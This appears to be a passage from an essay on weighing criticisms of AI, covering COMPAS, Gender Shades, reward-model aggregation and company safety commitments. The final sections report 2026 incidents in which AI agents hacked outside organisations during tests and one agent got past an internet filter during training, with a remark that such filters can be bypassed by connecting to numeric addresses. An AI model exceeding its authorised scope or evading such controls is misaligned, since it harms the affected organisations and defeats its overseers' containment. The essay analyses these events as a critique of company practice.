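ProPublica was less careful in defending its finding than in making it. In its public answer to Northpointe, it wrote that COMPAS misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants", compared with 23% of white ones. Those are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 37% of the black ones and 41% of the white ones did not reoffend, so the sentence as printed is wrong about which group was misclassified more often.

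A second mistake concerns base rates, which Northpointe had accused ProPublica of neglecting. In its technical response, ProPublica denied this and cited likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one, but this ignores the base rates and contradicts its own table. White defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 against 1.06. Multiplying these by the ratios gives odds of 1.45 for white defendants and 1.70 for black defendants, or chances of 59% and 63%.

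These mistakes don't affect the original false positive rates, and a larger one in the data hardly changes them. ProPublica dropped people it had followed for less than two years if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Having too many reoffenders in the data hardly changes the FPR, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, or the FNR, which is calculated only from people who did. The error therefore doesn't give engineers a good reason to ignore the whole investigation. It has more effect on the PPV, the measure that Northpointe preferred.

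Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. That was fair to check, but the disparity grew when ProPublica counted only high scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to have a high score.

ProPublica's other main claim was that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This doesn't show that COMPAS used race, because the program also considered factors ProPublica hadn't adjusted for, such as education and employment. Outsiders couldn't trace the source of the difference because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its exact calculation secret. In 2018 Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* corrected other researchers who had written that the risk score used 137 inputs, when it used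 far fewer. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) blames the company's secrecy for several faulty outside analyses, including ProPublica's.

Northpointe, now called equivant, still offers COMPAS. The mathematics has not changed, and legislators have mostly had to choose on other grounds. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. A score that also relies on a defendant's record may fall outside the ban.

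### Gender Shades and the faces of 1,270 politicians

In the next dispute, the company's objections were about the task and the settings. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested software that labels a face as male or female. For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified the members' skin types. In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service.

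Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon's Rekognition and a product from a smaller company, Kairos. They published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

| | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
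| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter men. Overall error rates hid most of the problem. In 2017 Microsoft's product was right about 93.7% of all the faces, and a salesperson could have truthfully quoted that figure to a customer whose users were mostly darker-skinned women.

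Buolamwini and Gebru anticipated one technical objection, that the African parliaments' photographs were simply of lower quality. They looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were comparable in quality to the European ones and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. The paper makes a mistake in terminology that doesn't affect this finding. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the totals add up only if the figures are the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.

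### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied that the audit had tested face analysis, which guesses an attribute such as gender, while police used face recognition, which compares a face with stored photographs to identify the person. A product can be bad at one task and good at the other, and Buolamwini and Gebru had left identification and verification to future work. Amazon's objection was therefore sound against anyone who cited the 31.4% as the rate at which Rekognition would misidentify suspects.

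Amazon's distinction between face recognition and gender classification did not answer the finding, because Amazon sold the gender classifier too. Buolamwini answered that a company with one biased face product should not expect people to assume its others were free of bias. That is a good reason to test the others, but it can't replace the test. Amazon also reported that its own trial, with about a million faces, produced no false matches. But this trial tested recognition, so by Amazon's own distinction it was not evidence about the classifier.

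The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied much of the missing evidence in December 2019, when it tested 189 recognition algorithms from most of the industry. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. The critics' suspicion about recognition was correct for much of the industry, but it remained unproven for Rekognition, which Amazon had not submitted. NIST also found that some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups when searching a database.

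Amazon's other objection concerned the confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a customer should ignore the software's answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police work, but the American Civil Liberties Union had used the default setting of 80% in 2018, when Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. The Eticas Foundation also cites that test against the product. A higher threshold reduces false matches, so Amazon was right that the result didn't show how Rekognition would perform at 99%. But the critics were worried about every use Amazon allowed, and Amazon let customers choose the setting. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, its best-known police customer, said it didn't use a threshold.

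Confidence thresholds can also make an error rate look better than it is. IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test on its improved product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence. In the 2017 test, its software's confidence scores were near 100% for lighter faces but ranged down to about 75% for darker women, so a 99% threshold would probably have excluded more faces from that group than from any other. To compare the groups fairly, a reader would also need to know how many faces the threshold excluded from each.

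### What the companies changed

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and all improved most on darker women. The companies had not received the test photographs, so they couldn't simply have trained on them. Raji and Buolamwini took this as evidence that naming companies in public works. It is decent evidence, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had been improving as well. IBM also drew a new complaint when, to get more varied training data, it assembled photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them.

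In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the companies went beyond fixing the software. IBM left the face recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would remove gender classification from its face service, although its product had performed best in the second audit. Improved accuracy had addressed the complaint about errors, but not the question of whether a company should guess strangers' gender.

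The argument about thresholds has outlasted the products that started it. In December 2025 the British government acknowledged test results for the software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Police chiefs had earlier ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the disparity, but reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Engineers could tell the chiefs how many leads and false matches to expect at each setting, but not how many false matches to accept in exchange for a lead.

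## Ask which decision the criticism could change

Critics of the British police software could point to a setting that somebody had to choose. Ethical criticism of AI is often less specific. Telling a company that its chatbot should be just or inclusive doesn't help the people training it decide which data to collect or which behaviour to reward. They may set such criticism aside because it gives them nothing to act on.

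Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the scoping argument. In their account, AI ethics concentrates on criticising whole social systems, so engineers find its recommendations hard to formalise and build into model training. They accept that calls for justice or inclusivity matter morally, and they don't say whether the argument is right. They discuss it alongside the AI ethics community's complaint that AI safety's concern with extinction draws money and talent away from harms people already suffer, and suggest that the two complaints help explain why the communities so rarely work together.

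The scoping argument is fair insofar as anyone who asks a training team for a change should be able to say what the change is. But it assumes the model is what should change.

### When the fault is not in the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues had questioned that assumption six years earlier in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They belong to the field they criticise, which tries to make machine learning predictions fair, and they draw on older critics of AI such as Philip Agre, who wanted engineers to examine their own habits of thought. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. This makes software reusable, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the court or employer using the software, not of the software itself, so a team that looks only inside the box can neither produce fairness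 nor check for it.

A vendor of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some level if the court uses certain thresholds. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the scores, and they often don't. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants. If judges release half of the white defendants it recommends detaining but only a quarter of the black ones, the court will detain 15% of white defendants and 22.5% of black defendants. An engineer told only that the system was unjust would search the model and find nothing wrong, but the court could change how its judges use the scores.

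Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four others. In the portability trap, a team moves a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. If a CV screen wrongly passes a weak applicant, the employer holds an extra interview, but wrongly rating a defendant high risk can keep that person in jail. In the formalism trap, a team mistakes a formula for the whole of fairness. Dismissing an employee because of race is illegal, while dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a measure of outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. In the ripple effect trap, a team forgets that people react to a new tool. Judges who see a score for dangerousness may come to give it more weight than rehabilitation. In the solutionism trap, a team starts from the technology and never asks whether anyone should build it.

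It is still possible to act on ethical demands. Selbst and colleagues, for example, discuss the demand that people be able to contest a decision. They suggest meeting it with a model whose workings a lawyer can follow and a formal procedure for the defence to tell the judge that the data are wrong or the client's situation is unusual. An engineer can supply the model but needs the court to create the procedure.

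Selbst and colleagues ask a lot of designers. Their advice may call for legal and social research before any programming starts, and they admit that not every researcher will have a suitable partner for it. Someone could also use the traps to object to any tool, since nobody can describe a social setting completely. They partly guard against this by requiring a comparison with the existing human process, which has its own biases.

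### One criticism of alignment, step by step

One criticism is that preference training imposes some people's values on everyone. Dai made a version of it when she asked which values the companies had chosen, and whose. An engineer learns very little from this criticism as a slogan. Whether an engineer could learn more from it depends on what the training does with people's values.

The developer fits a reward model to the choices that raters make between pairs of answers, and the model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

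P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict the raters' choices. In the last step, optimisation, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually while limiting how far it drifts from the original model.

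Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A gives an opinion, answer B sets out the arguments on each side, and answer C declines to discuss it. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40%, who don't want moral opinions from a machine, rank them B, C, A. The developer collects many comparisons, in which each pair of answers appears equally often.

| Comparison | Raters who pick the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
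|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

If each answer is compared once with each of the others, A wins an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons, B wins 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C wins 0.4. No set of single scores can reproduce all three percentages in the middle column. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the training will push the chatbot towards B even though a majority of raters prefer A to B.

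Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. If data is unlimited, all pairs are equally frequent and the model can give any answer any score, the reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. A hundred raters would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, which are the expected wins multiplied by a hundred. The rankings match because, at the best fit, an answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins (for A, 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2), and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total.

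Although C is nobody's favourite, leaving it out would make A the winner, by 60 to 40 over B. The fitted model would also put A first if raters saw A against B more than twice as often as they saw each of the other pairs. Both choices settle whether the chatbot gives moral opinions, though a team might think of them as matters of convenience in assembling a data set. Raters could also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first with 1.2 expected wins, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

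### Whether "imposes" is the right word

In this example the majority doesn't get its favourite, but B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Plenty of people would call B a fair compromise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a contrasting case. A company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but may deprive a poorer student of information that would have made college affordable.

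Siththaranjan and colleagues call information like a rater's income hidden context, meaning that it influences the choice but the reward model never receives it. Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Suppose one answer gives half of the users 3 units of benefit and takes 1 from the other half, while a second answer gives half of them 1 and takes 3 from the rest. If asked whether they prefer each answer to no answer, users would split evenly both times, although the first answer does good on average and the second does harm. The researchers prove that no method can recover this difference from comparisons alone, however many the company collects.

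The problem doesn't arise if raters differ only through random mistakes that are equally likely for every answer. The reward model then orders the answers by their average value, as one would hope. An engineer who believes that raters mostly agree therefore has a reply to the criticism, but has to check that they do.

The slogan is roughly right about the method but wrong about who benefits. Preference training combines people's values by applying a particular voting rule to the raters and answers the company happened to select, and it can override a majority or a minority. A critic who said this would have pointed the engineer to the voting rule and the choice of raters and answers.

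### What engineers can change and what they can't settle

An engineer can change who does the rating. The college chatbot's maker could recruit more low-income students, or have only them rate answers about grants. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) questions how much recruitment can achieve. It argues that even raters from all over the world have reason to give the ratings they think their mostly Western employers want, and that people who do this work aren't typical of their societies. The paper cites earlier research for the claim about incentives but doesn't say how large the effect is. A company could find out by telling some raters that the client is American and others that it is local, then comparing their ratings. If the effect is large, a company could hire raters in many countries and still get ratings that reflect something close to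 one country's values.

The team can also change how it models disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They used a public data set from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model, trained without information about which criterion the raters had used, scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. For one of the new models, the figure was 13.4% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. That model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

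This is good evidence that a model can detect disagreement that nobody labelled. It is weaker evidence about a finished product, because the tests used reward models rather than chatbots trained with them. The method also isn't neutral, because judging answers by the bottom of their range penalises whatever people disagree about. On the question about meat, it would count against A, which some raters love and others dislike.

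Finally, the team can change the voting rule. Under Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority, A would win on the same comparisons because it beats both B and C. Other rules can need different data, so someone has to think about the rule before the rating begins. For example, a developer who wanted the answer that most raters put first couldn't in general work it out from paired comparisons, and would have to ask raters for their favourites or for full rankings.

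Engineering can't determine which rule is legitimate. One can defend B because everyone can live with it, A because most people prefer it, and information about grants because a few people need it badly. A better reward model doesn't settle these old arguments about voting and fairness. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* divides the problem into justifying the values a system follows and establishing that somebody had the authority to choose them. Even a perfectly accurate survey of raters would leave the question of authority open.

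Technical researchers recognise this too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's faults, lists the question of whose values an AI system should have as a fundamental problem of alignment that better preference training wouldn't solve, so an engineer can't reasonably dismiss it as an outsider's confusion.

The computer scientist Aaron Snoswell addresses his criticism to people outside the training team. In *What is 'AI alignment'?* (2023), he argues that technologists shouldn't decide which values count, and that public debate and democratic institutions should set the rules for AI. He warns against treating feedback from a broader pool of people as a substitute for that process, because people who rate answers have no say over the larger questions. A training team can't carry out his proposal, but he specifies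 who should decide, so the scoping argument's objection to vagueness doesn't apply.

### The wider case against preference training

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that preference training has improved language models, but argue that it falls far short of making AI safe or ethical. They give many reasons, some stronger than others.

They object that developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest without settling what the words mean. Their best evidence is an admission by Anthropic's researchers that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They attribute the quotation to Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using written principles. Their preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), attributes it to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement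 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and the later version appears to have swapped the two references. The error is small, but it could mislead readers about which method let raters decide what counts as harmful.

They also complain that asking which of two answers is less harmful implies a tolerance for harm. It doesn't, because one of the two may be harmless, and repeated comparisons can move a model a long way. But the complaint has a sounder basis than the one they offer. The reward model's formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of its predictions. A high score shows that raters preferred an answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is good enough to give to anyone. The developer has to set that standard separately.

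Other points lead more directly to engineering work. Raters judge answers in isolation, while many harms appear only when somebody acts on the advice. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention a method that shows raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. They cite an experiment in which people marked down short or ungrammatical answers more than answers with factual errors. They also cite research finding that people and reward models sometimes rate an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. A company can write better instructions, pay raters to check facts, and test whether the chatbot changes a correct answer when a user objects.

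The article is weaker on what language models are. It asserts without evidence that they cannot reason, and its examples of trained models are ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Llama 2. An engineer would be right to ask for newer evidence on both points, but neither weakness affects what the article says about raters' incentives or who chooses the values.

### Written rules in place of raters' guesses

Practice has changed since those models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Both documents describe at length how the company wants its models to behave and what should come first when instructions conflict. Developers can train a model on such a document, or have another model use it to compare answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. A critic who writes in 2026 that anonymous crowdworkers decide a chatbot's values is therefore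 partly out of date.

The criticism still applies in a different form, because company employees write the documents. Under both documents, the chatbot should generally give a balanced account of contested political questions rather than its own opinion. For the question about meat, that probably means choosing B, and the company made that choice in advance instead of leaving it to the reward model. Both companies have consulted about a thousand members of the public on documents like these, but the companies decide which suggestions to adopt.

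Written rules make the criticism easier to act on. A critic can quote a sentence, say whom it disadvantages and propose another, and someone at the company has the authority to change it. Businesses and users can also adjust much of a chatbot's behaviour, so the company doesn't choose for everyone, although many people will presumably keep its defaults.

A document still leaves much to training. In the Constitutional AI paper, the model that compared answers had to pick the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". A wise answer isn't always polite, and the instruction includes no rule for choosing between them. If the judging model applies different principles to different comparisons and the reward model receives only the verdicts, the principles become hidden context, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in Siththaranjan and colleagues' test. Outsiders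 can read the constitution, but they can't tell from it how strongly the training enforces each part.

### "Do not build this"

Some criticisms would be useless to anybody. Suppose a critic writes that AI should serve all of humanity. The company can agree without changing anything, because the sentence is compatible with answers A, B and C, with any voting rule, and with either releasing the chatbot or scrapping it. Engineers can test for this by describing two options and asking which one the critic would reject. If the critic can't name any option that the criticism rules out, even after someone explains the choices, the scoping argument is a fair reply.

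"Do not build this" could change the decision of a board considering whether to fund the product, or of a legislature considering whether to permit it. It can't help an engineer choose between two ways of fitting a reward model, because both assume that the company is going ahead. Under the scoping argument, a criticism is specific only if it leads to a change in the model, so this demand would count as vague even though it is clear.

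For defendants awaiting trial, Selbst and colleagues suggest starting from the goal of detaining fewer people and asking first whether a risk score would help. They want designers to compare it with policies that make a score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. An engineer employed to improve the score can't adopt such a policy, but the authorities who run the courts may be able to. A Pennsylvania law required a risk assessment for sentencing, so the criticism there should have gone to the legislators, because the requirement would have remained even if a designer had declined the job.

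A clear recommendation can still be a bad one. If judges are more biased without a score than with one, refusing to build the score also harms people, so the critic has to compare the bias in both cases. A company may also reply that a competitor will build the product if it doesn't. That is a reason to take the demand to a legislature, which can bind both companies, not to dismiss it as meaningless.

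Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say that developers should stop building overly large general-purpose models and prefer small ones with limited purposes. Nobody tuning a chatbot can act on that demand, but a chief executive, an investor or a government could, and each would be entitled to ask what people would lose by giving up the large models.

Before saying that a criticism can't be acted on, an engineer should ask who could act on it. Often the accurate reply will be "that isn't my decision". Unlike "there is nothing here to decide", this reply commits the engineer to saying whose decision it is. But it can become an evasion if everyone gives it. The training team may refer the critic to the policy department, which says that such questions are for lawmakers, who say that they don't understand the technology. In preference training, the engineers are best placed to stop this, since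 few others know that the method contains a voting rule. They needn't choose the rule themselves, but they can tell the board that the chatbot currently favours B, that most raters preferred A, and what it would take to change this.

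## Judge claims about company conduct on the record

Few people besides an engineer could tell the board that most raters preferred answer A. The board's decision to change the training or launch on schedule is then a matter of company conduct. Of the five kinds of claim a criticism can contain, claims about conduct usually require the least knowledge of how models work. To judge whether a company kept a promise, a reader needs to know what it promised and when, what it did afterwards, and who could have held it to the promise.

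Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of voluntary rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards as those abilities grow. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses it found after the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which anyone can understand. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Such tests can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, but seeing this takes some knowledge of language models. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial error was low, and a critic would need technical help to judge whether it was right.

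Technical knowledge also helps when a company says nobody can build a promised safeguard, or when people disagree about what a failure shows.

### The case against voluntary promises

Critics often say that AI companies will abandon their voluntary commitments once keeping them means falling behind competitors. They began making this argument several years before the events we can now test it against.

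Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics, but he thought they would not work as they do in medicine. Doctors have duties to their patients, while a company's staff have their main duties to its shareholders. Medicine has also spent centuries working out what good practice requires, and it has ethics committees and licensing boards that can stop a negligent doctor from practising. A programmer can go on programming after being expelled from a professional body. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. A company that signs a code without enforceable obligations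 gives up nothing and may improve its reputation.

The comparison may make medicine look better than it should, since, as Mittelstadt acknowledges, medicine adopted some of its research rules only after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. His conclusion is also fairly modest. He argues that principles aren't enough without regulation, and he accepts that fear of bad publicity can push a company to behave well while the public is watching.

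Luke Munn went further in the title of a 2022 article, *The uselessness of AI ethics*. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites him and Mittelstadt for the complaint that AI principles are toothless and vague. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers a partial reply to the charge of uselessness. It accepts that critics have found such principles vague but proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against them before release. A vague principle can prompt a useful question, though the company would still decide what to do about the answer.

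*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studies the people whom companies put in charge of ethics. It draws on interviews with 17 people at large technology companies with headquarters or sizeable offices in California, most of whom had strong technical backgrounds. One executive worried that a company following rules its rivals ignored would be "at a disadvantage". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. If managers see it this way, they will pay for ethics when they expect a scandal or a lawsuit, but have less reason to when the people harmed can't cause them trouble. But Metcalf and colleagues also note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The public therefore hears more about failures than about restraint, which makes companies look worse than they are, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

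### What ethics staff describe

Ali and colleagues, three researchers at Stanford and one at Google, studied what happens after a company announces its principles. They spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 people. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers included four machine learning staff without that focus because they wanted to hear from the people ethics staff have to persuade.

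The interviewees mostly found engineers and product managers friendly. But managers set launch dates and rewarded people for meeting them, so few powerful people supported a review that might delay a launch. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, when changes were expensive. One participant, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Another participant left a job because he expected to have to expose any problem that surfaced near a launch, with no protection if he did.

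Lack of technical understanding doesn't explain these obstacles. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit asked whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%, and often no legal standard specified one. A director who had never consulted his company's fairness team said that ethical issues rarely surfaced at the company because it was well managed, although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

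The study is good evidence of how a principle can fail to affect a product, but not of how often that happens. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who took part may have been unusually frustrated, or people with worse stories may not have been free to tell them. A few participants described companies with mandatory reviews at the start of development, and generally approved of the reviews. The interviews mainly concerned unfairness and similar harms, so they don't show how companies treat promises about catastrophic risks.

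### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

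Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is a few months behind, which is the case that worries people who doubt voluntary commitments. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

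The company has argued publicly that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had acted slowly and that its thresholds had been harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish.

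An engineer can explain much better than most critics why those tests are hard to interpret. But the argument about competitors depends on whether rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and on whether its staying in the race reduces the danger more than the added competition increases it. An economist or a historian of arms control may be able to judge this at least as well as someone who trains models. Anthropic may be right, but it also earns money by staying in the race, so its word shouldn't settle the question.

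The policy's history doesn't support the claim that voluntary commitments are useless. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that in May 2025 it introduced the stricter protections the policy required, at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. This account is Anthropic's own, though outsiders can check the dates. The record suggests that the company kept the commitment while the cost was reasonable and withdrew it when it expected the next steps to be much harder, which is close to what the critics predicted.

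In return, Anthropic promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review them publicly. Outsiders will therefore have more information but a weaker promise. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company is free to do that, and being free to pause doesn't replace an obligation to do so.

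### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The document is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. The internal team and the outside reviewer are to report to an independent committee of the board.

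The accord's commitment to hire auditors is more specific than a promise to be fair, and auditors cost money. But the accord is legally unenforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring an undemanding auditor, and the signatories will meet to settle the standards themselves.

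It is too early to know whether the companies will keep the accord, so critics can cite it only as an example of a promise without penalties. Critics without technical training can start checking it by asking each company who its auditor is, who pays the auditor, and whether the auditor may publish its findings. They would need technical help to judge whether the auditor's tests could catch a model hacking other systems.

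### The pauses of August and September

The best evidence against the critics is that companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

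OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent triggered the pause by getting past a filter on its internet access during training and querying an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

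The claim that AI companies always put the launch first is therefore wrong. These decisions presumably cost money, and the companies made them while competing with each other. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is particularly strong evidence because it reportedly rested on internal tests, not on harm that outsiders had seen.

The narrower criticism, that a company's promise doesn't bind it, still holds. OpenAI chose when to restart its largest run, and six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pauses also came while the companies were under unusual scrutiny, and Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Mittelstadt's account allows for good behaviour under those conditions. A costly pause over a problem the public never hears about would be a harder test, but Metcalf and colleagues' point about unlaunched products implies that outsiders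 would probably not learn of it.

The pauses also count against Anthropic's argument about competitors. Both companies stopped part of their work without waiting for an agreement that bound the whole industry, which shows that a company has some room to stop despite competition. This doesn't refute the argument, because a few weeks' delay sets a company back much less than an open-ended one.

### What an engineer can add

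Suppose a critic says that the agent that queried an outside chatbot was trying to escape. An engineer might reply that the filter worked by controlling the look-up of website names, and that software can often get round such a filter by ordinary means, such as connecting directly to a numerical address. Somebody would have to read the agent's logs to know whether it had looked for a way out or stumbled on one. This is a good answer to the claim about escape, but it also strengthens the criticism of the company. If engineers know that such filters are easy to get round, the critic can ask why OpenAI relied on one while training its most capable models.

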